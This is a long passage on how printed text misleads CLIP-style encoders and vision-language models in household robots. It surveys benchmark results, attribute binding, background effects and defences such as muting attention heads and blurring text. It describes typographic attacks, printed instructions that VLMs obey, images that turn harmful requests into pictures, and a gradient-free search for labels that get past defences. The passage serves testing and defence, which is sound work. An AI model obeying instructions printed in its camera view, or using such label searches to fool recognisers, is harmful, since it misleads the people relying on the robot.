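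SCAM is better for comparing models than for predicting a robot's error rate. When a note on a clock says "taxi", the word has to overcome a large difference in appearance. The two spray cans in the running example score within 0.01 of each other, so a much weaker effect could reverse their order. But a fetching robot also compares several objects with one phrase. If somebody asks for hairspray, a note saying "taxi" should matter little, while the word "HAIRSPRAY" on or beside the disinfectant could make the robot fetch the wrong can.

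### Why some models resist better

Training data made a large difference when Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders of the same design. An encoder trained on a large unfiltered web collection chose the object over the handwritten word 88.7% of the time. The figure was 71.2% when the collection's makers had kept only the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored highly. This fits Lin and colleagues' earlier finding that captions which repeat printed words teach an encoder to spot text, since a filter based on CLIP favours such pairs. An encoder trained on the largest version of another collection, DataComp, scored 68.4%, compared with 80.1% for one trained on a smaller version.

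The evidence on encoder design is weaker. These encoders cut an image into square patches, and those with smaller patches were generally less accurate, perhaps because smaller patches preserve the shapes of letters. SigLIP's training method may also help. When trained on the same data, SigLIP encoders averaged 75.8% and CLIP encoders 69.0%, but this compares only two pairs of models, and nearly all of the difference comes from the larger pair. Encoder size made no clear difference.

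A VLM adds a language model to the encoder, which can compensate for some of the encoder's weakness. Every LLaVA model in the test uses the OpenAI encoder that scored 34% by itself, yet the largest LLaVA reached 85%. The encoder's output must therefore still contain information about the object, and some language models make better use of it than others. Larger models did not always score higher, though. LLaVA with 13 billion parameters did no better than the version with 7 billion, and Google's Gemma 3 scored 58% with 4 billion parameters, 52% with 12 billion and 82% with 27 billion.

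Westerhoff and colleagues tried two remedies that had little effect. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question left the models about as vulnerable as before. Retraining LLaVA with an encoder that had lost only 25 points in the test, compared with 65 for the original encoder, made LLaVA no more robust. A builder who chooses a VLM for its encoder's SCAM score therefore still has to test the VLM itself. Instructions might work better when given to the encoder. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that accepts instructions about what to represent, and telling it to ignore text made it more robust to stickers naming the wrong class.

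### Evidence from 2026

The newest models in SCAM date from 2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger ones. GPT-4o lost only three points, so the best current VLMs may well get almost every SCAM photograph right. But robots often rely on smaller models and on encoders such as SigLIP. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July 2026) found that irrelevant text still misled CLIP encoders and VLMs built on them, and reduced the errors by intervening on the internal parts that carry text.

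Video provides a more direct sign that the problem persists. In April 2026, *When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduced 6,057 test samples comprising videos with no added text, text that matches the scene, or text that contradicts it. A range of VLMs tended to repeat the contradictory text. For example, models confirmed that someone was using a whisk to shape an omelette when the added text falsely said so. However, text laid over a whole video resembles a caption, which a model has some reason to treat as information about the video, so the result doesn't show how often the same models would be misled by a label on a can.

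Current VLMs can read such a label. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, asked six models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to transcribe words drawn in sharp outlines. Without special guidance, the models transcribed between 80% and 99% of the phrases perfectly. This does not establish whether they would identify an object by the words on it rather than by its appearance.

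Besides the sharp phrase, the same images contained a second phrase in soft shading. People read the shaded phrase 96% of the time, while the models read it at most 1% of the time, even when told where to look. Shrinking the images from 512 to 64 pixels across erased the sharp phrase, and the models then read the shaded one in at least 94% of cases. The words that affect a robot may therefore differ from the ones a person notices on a package, and they can change with image size. A test should use images at the resolution the robot's recogniser receives.

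### Words that name and words that instruct

If a robot asked for hairspray hands over a can of disinfectant because the can has HAIRSPRAY printed on it, the text has misnamed the object. Printed text can also act as a command. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in simulated and real settings that VLMs can obey instructions printed on physical objects (*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*). A robot could resist one of these errors but not the other, so passing a misnaming test is little evidence that it will ignore printed commands.

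In *Reading Between the Pixels* (April 2026), Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg measured in detail how font size, blur and rotation change the effect of text in images. They turned 1,000 harmful requests into images and counted how often four VLMs complied. Their percentages depend partly on how well each model refuses harmful requests, which has nothing to do with naming objects. Their evidence about when text is too small or too blurred for a model to read does apply to object naming.

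In images 1,024 pixels across, compliance was low at a font size of 6 pixels, rose steeply up to 10 or 12, and then levelled off. For Mistral-Large-3, it was 15.0% at 6 pixels, 67.9% at 8 and 73.5% at 10. Moderate blur had little effect, but heavy blur cut Mistral's rate from 74.5% to 26.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 18.0% to 0.7%. Rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved both models' rates, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 6%.

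Text size also affects how often models misname objects. In SCAM, average accuracy fell as the sticky note filled more of the picture. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024), which tested earlier VLMs, found that font size, colour and opacity influenced whether text misled them.

Printed text appears larger in a robot's camera image as the robot gets closer. A letter of height H at distance Z from the camera is about fH/Z pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels, letters 1 cm tall measure 3 pixels from 2 metres away, 6 pixels from 1 metre and 12 pixels from half a metre. A robot could therefore choose the right can from across the room, then switch to the wrong one as it approaches and the misleading word becomes legible, which a test from a single distance would miss.

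Balakrishnan and colleagues also tried to predict when text would take effect. They computed the embedding of each image and of the same request as plain text, scaled both to length 1, and measured the distance d between them. This is cosine similarity in another form:

d² = 2 − 2 cos(v, t)

A smaller distance means a closer match. With the JinaCLIP encoder, the average distance fell from 1.265 at a font size of 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, equivalent to cosine similarity rising from about 0.20 to 0.41. Across the twelve font sizes and two encoders, the correlation between distance and compliance was between −0.71 and −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation was also strongly negative across the different kinds of blur, rotation and contrast.

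Each correlation rests on only ten or twelve averages, and the smallest fonts account for much of it, so the correlations are weak evidence that the distance can predict which labels are dangerous. Without the 6- and 8-pixel fonts, the correlation with JinaCLIP is about −0.1 for Mistral, +0.2 for GPT-4o and +0.8 for Claude. Only Qwen3-VL's stays clearly negative, at about −0.6. For most of the models, the distance helps to identify text that is too small to read but doesn't rank legible text by its effect. A builder could use it to check whether an encoder can read a label at a given viewing distance, but would still need to test what the robot does with that label.

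### Accidental mislabelling

Most of these experiments add words to cause a mistake, whereas homes contain plenty of text that misleads by accident. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, studied CLIP's failures on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They split CLIP's image embeddings into thousands of components and calculated how much each one contributed to the score for a class name. They then looked for photographs that scored highly for the wrong class because one component contributed far more than usual. They found over 220 kinds of failure. Text in the picture was one of four recurring causes, along with ambiguous words such as "crane", compound nouns and misleading visual features.

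The search was designed to find failures, so it doesn't show how common they are. It shows that text can raise the score of the wrong class even when nobody is trying to deceive the model. Dreyer and colleagues also found that putting the class name into a phrase such as "an image of…" made CLIP better at telling real examples of the class from pictures that only contained the word. This is worth trying early because it requires no retraining.

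On the shelf, the most likely source of error may be a neighbouring label. The disinfectant's rectangular crop may include part of the word HAIRSPRAY from the can beside it. SCAM's photographs also show the word beside the object instead of on it. Blanking out everything in the crop outside the object's mask should help with neighbouring labels, but it would leave the text on the object itself.

Brand names are another plausible source of error. Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond to particular brands. If one company makes both hairspray and shampoo, its name on a bottle is evidence for either product, and a brand name that is also an ordinary word could match an unrelated object. Pictures on packaging could also cause errors, since some of the neurons respond to drawings as well as photographs and words. A strawberry on a shampoo bottle might raise the bottle's score when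 somebody asks for a strawberry. These are inferences from how CLIP works, not measured error rates.

Refilled containers pose a different problem. If somebody fills an old hairspray bottle with water for the plants, the printed text and the bottle's shape both wrongly indicate hairspray, so even perfect recognition of the bottle would not reveal what is inside. If the owner has written WATER on it, that handwriting is the best visible evidence of the contents, and the robot should trust it over the bottle's appearance. A robot should therefore not be made to ignore all text.

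### A four-condition test

A builder can measure the influence of text by placing four stickers of the same size, one at a time, on the same object. One is blank, one has a neutral word, one has the correct name and one has a wrong name. For the disinfectant, the wrong name should be HAIRSPRAY, because that is what the person will request. A neutral word of the same length, such as WEDNESDAY, makes a good comparison if it has the same font and colour. The builder has to cover the object's own printed text every time, or the test with the blank sticker won't be free of text.

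Suppose the real hairspray scores 0.27 against "hairspray" throughout, and the disinfectant gets the following invented scores:

| Sticker on the disinfectant | Disinfectant's score | Robot's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blank | 0.26 | Hairspray |
| WEDNESDAY | 0.25 | Hairspray |
| DISINFECTANT | 0.23 | Hairspray |
| HAIRSPRAY | 0.29 | Disinfectant |

Adding unrelated writing changes the score by 0.01, the difference between the blank sticker and WEDNESDAY. Replacing WEDNESDAY with HAIRSPRAY raises the score by 0.04, which isolates the effect of the misleading name. Replacing WEDNESDAY with DISINFECTANT lowers it by 0.02, which is how much a correct label helps the robot. Changing the label from the correct name to the wrong one therefore raises the score by 0.06, even though the object stays the same.

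The wrong printed name also defeats the minimum score that normally keeps the robot from choosing another object when the target is missing. With a minimum of 0.265, the robot accepts the real hairspray, which scores 0.27. If the hairspray is in another room, the robot rejects the disinfectant, which scores 0.26. But with HAIRSPRAY printed on it, the disinfectant scores 0.29 and the robot accepts it. The test should therefore include scenes without the target.

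The builder should then repeat the test with the stickers on the hairspray can, leaving the disinfectant unaltered, to see whether a wrong or missing label makes the robot overlook the target. If the robot finds the hairspray only when it is correctly labelled, it is recognising the label. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten class names onto images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. CLIP's accuracy was 87.37% without the names and 100% with the correct ones. High accuracy on normally labelled products is therefore weak evidence that a robot recognises the products themselves.

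The camera position, lighting and request should stay the same within each set of four, and the sets should cover many objects, several neutral words and a range of distances. Counting changes within matched pairs makes the result easier to interpret. For example, if the robot is right with the neutral word but wrong with the misleading one in 9 of 40 pairs, and the reverse happens in one pair, accuracy has fallen by 8 in 40, or 20 percentage points. The one reverse change gives some idea of ordinary variation.

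If the robot uses a VLM, the test should use the same request the robot sends to the VLM, such as "point to the hairspray", and allow the answer "none". A multiple-choice question like SCAM's lists the misleading word as a possible answer, which might make the VLM more likely to choose it.

Adding words to photographs digitally is quicker than attaching stickers to objects, and it works well as a first screen for CLIP-style encoders. In SCAM, digital text misled the average encoder in about 95% of the photographs where handwritten text did. For VLMs the overlap was only about 62%, although average accuracy was similar for both kinds of text. A builder using a VLM therefore needs physical labels to find out which objects are at risk. Iranmanesh and Liu used stickers in their simulated household to follow such errors through to the grasp.

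## Testing colour, material, background and object attributes

Even when a can's printed text is covered, an encoder may use the can's colour, material, shape or surroundings to match it to a name. The encoder should use colour if a person asks for "the blue towel", but colour isn't part of a request for "the towel", so a builder has to test both cases.

### Linking a colour to its object

Suppose a red mug and a blue bowl stand on a table. An encoder can detect "red", "mug", "blue" and "bowl" without representing that the mug is the red one. Researchers call the link between an attribute and its object binding. To see how it can go missing, imagine that the encoder has one embedding u for each concept and simply adds up the ones it finds:

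v = u_red + u_mug + u_blue + u_bowl

A picture of a blue mug and a red bowl gives the same four terms, and therefore the same total, as a picture of a red mug and a blue bowl, so no caption could match one picture better than the other.

CLIP barely distinguishes which attribute belongs to which object when it compares pictures with captions. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested it on computer-generated scenes of two objects, pairing each scene with a correct caption and a caption that swapped the objects' attributes. On three sets of scenes, CLIP chose the correct caption 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

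Yet CLIP's image embeddings do contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. The same researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property from a fixed embedding, to name an attribute of a given object, such as its colour. The probes were right 95% to 99% of the time, even for combinations absent from their training. As a control, the researchers trained other encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on those image embeddings were right only 66% of the time. Accuracy falls in cluttered scenes, from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

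Probes on the text embeddings were nearly perfect, so both encoders seem to record the link, but in forms that don't match. Koishigarina and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the text embedding t by a learned matrix A and leave the rest of CLIP alone:

score = v · (A t)

Training CLIP on correct and swapped captions raised its share of correct choices from 58% to 95% on held-out scenes from one synthetic collection. On real photographs with swapped captions, the share rose from 62% to 68% or 74%, depending on the training pictures. The training also made CLIP slightly worse at naming single objects.

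The repair may not carry over to new combinations. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on objects withheld from training. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right colours and shapes, but those for images combined them correctly less than 20% of the time. CLIP therefore seems to store many combinations individually instead of building them by a common rule. This is compatible with the success of the probes, which only had to read an attribute from an embedding that CLIP had already produced.

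CLIP-style training can produce such a rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small models from scratch and found that they bound attributes almost perfectly in unseen objects once training covered enough of the possible combinations. The models needed about half of the combinations when there were 400, and about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. The embeddings of the successful models were best described by formulas that multiply concept terms as well as adding them. The product of "red" and "mug" differs from the product of "blue" and "mug", so swapping the colours changes the total. The scenes were synthetic and mostly given to the models as symbols, so the results can't be used to estimate how many captioned photographs a household robot's encoder would need.

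Scoring a separate crop for each object avoids much of the problem. Suppose four crops get these scores against "red mug": 0.30 for a red mug, 0.27 for a red bowl, 0.26 for a blue mug and 0.23 for a blue bowl. Being red adds 0.04 and being a mug adds 0.03. The red mug scores highest without any binding of colour to object, because its crop is the only one with both properties.

Two problems remain. If the red mug is gone, the red bowl ranks first, because colour counts for slightly more than the noun. Wu and colleagues saw something similar with TidyBot, where "white socks" could match almost anything white. And if the rectangle around the blue mug also includes part of the red bowl, the crop contains both a mug and something red, and may score as well as a red mug would.

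### Changing one attribute in a caption

Detectors that search the whole image need a different test. *The devil is in the fine-grained details* (Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues, 2023) introduces FG-OVD, a benchmark built from photographs whose objects were already labelled with their colour, material, pattern and transparency. A language model turned each object's labels into a caption, and software then replaced one or more attributes to make wrong captions. For the towel on the shelf, the correct caption might be "a blue striped fabric towel" and a wrong one "a blue dotted fabric towel", which is a hard negative because only one word is wrong.

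The detector receives the correct caption and five wrong ones, and only its highest-scoring caption for each location counts. The measure is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when boxes have the right location and caption. In the easiest version, the wrong captions describe other objects.

| Detector | Captions of other objects | Three attributes changed | Two changed | One changed |
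| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detic | 69.7 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 11.5 |
| OWL-ViT (large) | 65.1 | 44.0 | 39.3 | 26.5 |
| OWLv2 (large) | 63.2 | 42.8 | 41.2 | 25.4 |
| Grounding DINO | 62.7 | 30.1 | 27.9 | 16.6 |
| ViLD | 56.6 | 39.9 | 36.1 | 22.1 |

Detic, which finds objects in the HomeRobot pipeline, was the best of the eight detectors tested when the captions described different objects and the worst when one attribute changed. Its score had already fallen sharply with three attributes wrong, so it seems to have made little use of attributes. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that training on class names made it better at recognising categories but worse at finer detail. A builder who chose Detic for its high score on a standard detection test would have missed this weakness.

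In a separate test with two wrong captions per object, the detectors scored about 40 on average when the wrong captions changed the colour, 34 for material, and 27 each for pattern and transparency. Results varied widely between detectors. The large OWLv2 scored 53.3 on colour and 12.2 on transparency, while Detic did worst on colour. Bianchi and colleagues think web captions mention colour more often than transparency or pattern, which would explain the general order. Some of the colour mistakes may be harmless, since the 29 colours include similar shades such as "blue" and "light blue".

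These scores come from older detectors. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists newer ones, such as YOLO-World and OV-DINO, and devotes two of its eight kinds of detection test to fine-grained recognition. The clearest warning about a current model is still SAM 3's weakness with altered materials in Liang and colleagues' test. They checked whether SAM 3 would accept a false name, which is easier to get wrong than a choice between a true caption and a false one, so the result isn't comparable with FG-OVD. Material is still worth testing, and I would not assume that newer models handle pattern and transparency better.

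### Unusual backgrounds or similar objects

Researchers disagree about how often the background causes CLIP's mistakes. CounterAnimal, a benchmark of 45 animal classes, divides photographs into an easy set and a hard set by CLIP's accuracy, and treats the lower accuracy on the hard set as a sign that unusual backgrounds mislead the model. *Concept Regions Matter* disputes this. It found that a CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but that the background drove only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors. Background-driven errors therefore affected about 2% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, a difference that explains less than a tenth of the 14.5-point gap between the sets. Across the whole benchmark, about 60% of errors were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

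The researchers sorted the errors by mapping which image regions supported CLIP's wrong answer and checking whether those regions lay mostly on the object or in the background. If they lay on the object, the researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether the right and wrong classes looked alike. But photographs in the two sets also differ in pose, size and viewpoint, so sorting the errors can't establish how CLIP would have classified the same animal against another background.

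The same paper therefore introduced COVAR, a set of controlled variants. The researchers took 50 photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image editor to place the objects in new surroundings, such as beaches and kitchens. They then changed one other factor at a time. The table gives results for one of OpenAI's CLIP models (ViT-B/16). The last two columns show shares of its errors.

| Variant | Accuracy | Background-driven | Similar classes |
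| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% | 43.7% |
| New background, cropped | 54.8% | 13.1% | 48.0% |
| New background and viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 31.3% |
| New background, object at another scale | 25.0% | 33.9% | 23.7% |

Changing the viewpoint or the scale halved accuracy, but only changing the scale made background-driven errors much more common, raising them from about 7% of all pictures to 25%. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would not show this difference.

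COVAR also gives some support to the view that the background causes errors. Moving the objects to new surroundings lowered this model's accuracy by 23.8 percentage points on average, and by more than 50 points for some classes. The image editor may have damaged some objects, but such a large drop is hard to explain if the background has only a minor influence. One explanation is that familiar surroundings help CLIP choose between similar classes. Without them, it may confuse a jaguar with a cheetah while relying only on the animal. The map would then attribute the error to the object, even though the change of background caused it.

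Newer or larger encoders weren't reliably better. One SigLIP 2 model was right on 63.3% of the pictures with new backgrounds, but the background caused 25.3% of its errors. Among encoders trained on DataComp, a model with smaller image patches had fewer background-driven errors when the scale changed, 30.5% compared with 50.7%. In the SCAM tests, encoders with smaller patches tended to be more easily misled by printed words, so a builder may have to accept more of one weakness to reduce the other.

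The background of a robot's camera image often contains other objects it could be asked to fetch. In the TidyBot tests, Wu and colleagues found that CLIP's main mistake was to name something in the background of the close-up instead of the object in front. This finding rests on only about ten mistakes, since CLIP was right on 95.5% of 222 images. The detectors ViLD and OWL-ViT could isolate the object in front, but they scored 76.1% and 45.9% on the same images. They sometimes returned nothing, whereas CLIP always picks an answer from a list, which helps only if the list always includes the right one.

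The list also had only two to five broad categories, such as "clothing". CLIP's accuracy fell to 70.7% when it chose from the names of the objects in that test, and to 52.3% when it chose from the names in all the tests. A robot asked for hairspray has to distinguish it from other objects in the same category, so the 95.5% is a poor guide to how well it would fetch the right one.

### Shape and texture

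People often say that image recognisers rely on texture more than shape. The claim comes from earlier work on convolutional networks, an older design, and it fits CLIP less well. Researchers test it with pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Shape bias is the share of correct answers that follow the shape:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

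Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 CLIP models with 127 image classifiers trained without captions. The CLIP models were generally more shape-biased. One of them (ViT-B/32) had a shape bias of 0.575, but a version with smaller patches (ViT-B/16) had 0.473, so slightly more of its answers followed texture than shape.

Further training can change how much a model relies on shape rather than texture. When Tu and colleagues trained the two models on ImageNet's class labels, shape bias fell to 0.401 and 0.345. Training on the same pictures with CLIP's image-text matching kept it at 0.561 and 0.448, so the pictures were probably not the main cause of the drop. Fine-tuning at higher image resolution also made models more accurate on ordinary photographs but more reliant on texture. A builder who adapts an encoder to household products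 should repeat the shape test afterwards.

The balance also shifts during the original training. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed one OpenCLIP model and found a strong texture bias early on that declined as training continued. Although they followed only one model, the result is another reason not to assume that every CLIP-style encoder has the same bias.

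Shape helps a household robot tell a spray can from a towel, but it can't separate two cans of the same shape, so more shape bias isn't always better. In Tu and colleagues' tests on ordinary photographs, CLIP models coped better than other classifiers, relative to their overall accuracy, with unusual colours, textures and sizes. They did worse with unusual poses and partly hidden objects, and no better with unusual backgrounds. A can lying on its side, partly hidden behind a towel, is therefore a useful test.

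### A household test set

A builder can test these influences at home by changing one factor and making two requests, one whose answer should stay the same and one whose answer should change. The second request matters because a robot that ignores colour would pass every test in which colour is irrelevant.

| Change | Answer should stay the same | Answer should change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace a white sleeve on the hairspray can with a red one | "the hairspray" | "the red can" |
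| Replace a red mug and blue bowl with a blue mug and red bowl | "the mug" | "the red mug" |
| Replace a glass tumbler with a metal one of the same shape | "the tumbler" | "the glass tumbler" |
| Replace a striped towel with a plain one | "the towel" | "the striped towel" |
| Refill a clear bottle of water with orange juice | "the bottle" | "the orange juice" |
| Move the shelf's contents from the bathroom to the kitchen | "the hairspray" | "the hairspray in the bathroom" |
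| Lay the hairspray can on its side | "the hairspray" | "the can lying down" |

In several rows, the right answer to the last request is "none" either before or after the change. After the colours swap, for example, there is no red mug, so a robot that brings the blue mug or the red bowl has failed. An opaque bottle looks the same whatever is inside, so no recogniser can pass the contents test from appearance alone.

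Everything else should stay constant. The sleeves should cover the can's printed text in both conditions. When the hairspray moves to the kitchen, the disinfectant and towel should move with it so that the neighbouring objects stay the same. Using the same lamp and camera distance in both rooms will prevent a change in lighting or size from being mistaken for an effect of the kitchen. Distance should be tested separately, since scale had a large effect in COVAR.

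Results should be reported separately for each object. Dreyer and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP embeddings to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and then added red colouring to the test pictures. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas but rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. The average of the two fell by only about three points, so the average alone would have hidden a serious dependence on colour. Similarly, a red sleeve might help the robot find one product and make it miss another.

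If the robot exposes its scores, the builder should also record the target's lead over the next candidate, because a change can reduce that lead without changing which object the robot chooses. Suppose the hairspray leads the disinfectant by 0.010, and a new sleeve and a new room, tested separately, each reduce the lead by 0.006. The robot passes each test with a lead of 0.004. If the effects are additive, making both changes at once leaves the hairspray 0.002 behind, and the robot fetches the disinfectant. The builder should therefore test combinations of the changes that reduce the lead most.

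## Making the recogniser harder to mislead

If testing shows that a printed word can change the robot's choice, a builder can alter the encoder, edit the image before encoding, or check the encoder's output against other evidence. Most published defences covered here deal with printed text, and several block the pathway that carries text information through the encoder.

### How printed text reaches the match score

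The image network in many CLIP-style encoders is a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into square patches and turns each one into a token, which is a list of numbers. It also adds a summary token, which engineers call the class token. This token doesn't belong to any patch, but gathers information from the patches as the image passes through the network's layers. After the last layer, it becomes the image embedding that the software compares with "hairspray".

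Attention heads do the gathering. Each layer has several heads, and each head gives every token a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The head then adds this weighted sum to the summary token:

h = Σ_t a_t v_t

Here a_t is the weight on token t, and v_t is the information the head takes from that token. A head that puts most of its weight on patches containing letters mainly passes on information about the letters.

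In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) worked out where this happens. They added wrong class names to photographs and trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or the printed word from the summary token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually. The printed word was hard to recover in the early layers but much easier in the second half of the network, and by the end the classifiers recovered it over 99% of the time. The researchers then added text along the bottom of 10,000 other photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches fell on that strip. In the smallest encoder, only a few heads gave the strip unusually high attention. They were all in the second half, and the word became easy to recover just after them.

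They also tested whether these heads cause the errors. When they moved the heads' attention away from the patches and onto the summary token itself, the printed word had less influence over the answer. Moving it back increased the word's influence again.

### Four defences compared

The oldest of the four defences leaves these heads unchanged and adds a single made-up word before the object's name in the text prompt. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, trained this word with a two-part loss. One part is low when a picture with a wrong name on it still matches its true name, and the other is low when the word doesn't change the answers for ordinary pictures. On photographs of real objects with misleading labels, CLIP's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 64.5%, while its average on ten ordinary collections fell from 61.6% to 60.9%. The image embeddings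 stay the same, so a robot that has stored embeddings of objects around the home wouldn't have to compute them again.

Dyslexify mutes heads by setting their contribution to the summary token to zero. It ranks the heads by their attention to text, then tries muting them one at a time, testing on labelled photographs with and without added words. A head stays muted if that improves accuracy on the photographs with added words. The search stops when accuracy on the unaltered photographs would fall by one percentage point, or after ten unhelpful heads in a row. In the smallest encoder, it muted 8 of 144 heads. Hufe and colleagues repeated the search for an encoder specialised in skin lesions. Added words had cut its accuracy on one collection from 84.1% to 62.1%, and muting raised it to 81.4%. A robot builder could choose heads the same way, using photographs of household products.

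In July 2026, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* replaced this trial and error with a calculation. A head can attend to a patch without passing on anything about the letters in it, so attention alone is an unreliable guide. The method draws random directions u in the space of each head's output, and calculates how slightly more attention to a patch would change the output in that direction:

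attribution = a_t (v_t · u − h · u)

This is positive when the patch carries more of that direction than the head's current output does. The software averages the positive values separately over the patches with text and over the other patches. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.1, the head scores 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, while a head with no preference for text scores 0.5. The software mutes heads that score unusually high for their layer. It needs no labels because it adds the words to the images itself and so knows where they are. It used 1,280 images and took under a minute per encoder on one data-centre GPU.

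The same team also developed a method that learns the directions instead of drawing them at random. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to break each head's output into recurring patterns, then collected the photographs in which each pattern was strongest. The photographs for a Siamese cat pattern look alike, while those for a lettering pattern include product labels, watermarks and book covers, which have little in common apart from text. The average cosine similarity among the photographs is therefore high for cats and low for lettering, and the software mutes the heads with the lowest averages. This method needs no labels or added text.

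The photographs it uses need varied text. When Liu and colleagues overlaid the same five words across the collection, the scores almost stopped predicting which heads mattered, because CLIP treats photographs that share a word as similar. A builder who scored the heads using photographs of one brand's products could mute the wrong heads.

The table gives average accuracy for five OpenCLIP encoders. The attacked photographs come from RTA-100, a collection of 1,000 pictures of objects with misleading words, and the clean ones come from a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

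| Defence | Set-up data | Attacked | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | Labelled images with added words | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | Labelled images with added words | 66.1% | 81.3% |
| Concept localisation | 1,280 unlabelled images with added words | 71.7% | 81.0% |
| Label-free suppression, always on | Unlabelled images | 69.9% | 80.5% |
| Label-free suppression, adaptive | Unlabelled images, plus labelled attacked images to set a threshold | 67.7% | 81.4% |

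All four defences help, but even the best leaves more than a quarter of the attacked photographs misclassified. The order of the middle rows is uncertain because the Dyslexify figure comes from Liu and colleagues' own run, while Hufe and colleagues reported 68.5%, which would put Dyslexify ahead of the adaptive method. Results vary by encoder and test. On one encoder, Defense-Prefix scored 82.8% on a small collection and Dyslexify scored 60.6%, but Dyslexify did better on two other collections. A builder should compare the defences on the robot's own encoder. The July method is the natural one to try first because it is quick to set up and had the highest average.

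### Muting a head only when its output is unusual

A permanently muted head is also missing when the picture contains no text. Liu and colleagues therefore added a rule that mutes a selected head only when its output is unusually strong. They measure the size of the head's contribution to the summary token, φ, on text-free photographs, and record its mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each new image, the software mutes the head if

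(φ − μ) / σ > θ

Suppose a head's output has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the threshold θ is 1 standard deviation. The software then mutes the head whenever its output exceeds 2.4. A plain can produces 2.1, so the head works normally. With a HAIRSPRAY sticker on the can, the output rises to 3.0, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the software mutes the head.

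The rule cut the average loss on clean images from 1.0 to 0.2 percentage points, but it also reduced protection somewhat. The usual range can be narrow, however. Liu and colleagues chose each encoder's threshold by measuring accuracy on attacked images, and the best value for some encoders was only 0.25. If a head's outputs followed a bell curve, that threshold would mute it on about 40% of text-free images.

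A bigger problem for household use is that the rule responds to text whether or not the text is misleading. Nearly every package has printing on it, so the robot would often mute these heads for the real hairspray too. Muting them does little harm on clean images mostly because an encoder can recognise the objects in those images without a label.

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 46.9% and a loss of up to 1%. The improvement is in percentage points and comes from one encoder tested on fewer than 200 photographs. It rose from 39.4% to 86.2% with the heads permanently muted, while the adaptive rule gained 38.1 points on the same photographs. On RTA-100, the average gains were 14.8 points with permanent muting and 12.6 with the adaptive rule. The 1% loss is also an average. On clean images, the largest encoder lost 3.3 points with permanent muting and 0.4 with the adaptive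 rule.

The choice of heads matters. When Liu and colleagues muted the same number of late heads at random, twenty times per encoder, the average change in accuracy on attacked images ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9. Accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points.

### Where muting is weaker or untested

Muting heads works best for a robot that matches each crop by its summary token. Many VLMs use the patch tokens instead, and these can still carry information about the letters to the language model. The July method mutes a head's output for all patches in these models, but this raised average accuracy under attack by at most 1.7 points across seven VLMs. In Liu and colleagues' tests on one VLM, muting random heads did about as well as muting the selected ones, except on the hardest questions. A builder using a VLM has little reason to expect the large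 gains seen with CLIP.

The tests also use fixed collections of misleading labels, so they don't show what happens when somebody looks for a label that gets past the defence. A tester could look for one by printing many combinations of word, font, size and position, and keeping those that still fool the robot. Hufe and colleagues say such a test isn't feasible because the usual gradient methods can't optimise printed text against the model, but this search doesn't need gradients.

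Liu and colleagues give some reason to expect simple changes to the lettering to fail. In the smallest encoder, scrambled letters led to nearly the same ranking of heads as real words. The heads therefore seem to respond to lettering in general, and a new word or font would probably still activate them, though warped or very faint lettering might not. An attacker could also exploit heads that the method left active. These gaps matter less for accidental mislabelling at home than for deliberate attempts to deceive the robot.

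### Editing the image first

A builder can remove text from the image instead of changing the encoder. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector and heavily blurred every region it found. On ImageNet photographs with added words, blurring gave higher accuracy than Dyslexify for all five encoders. The smallest encoder's accuracy rose from 46.9% to 68.5% with blurring and to 66.8% with Dyslexify. Another's rose from 46.7% to 79.6% with blurring and to 68.8% with Dyslexify. Accuracy on ordinary photographs changed by less than 0.3 points. Using both defences together was no better overall than blurring alone.

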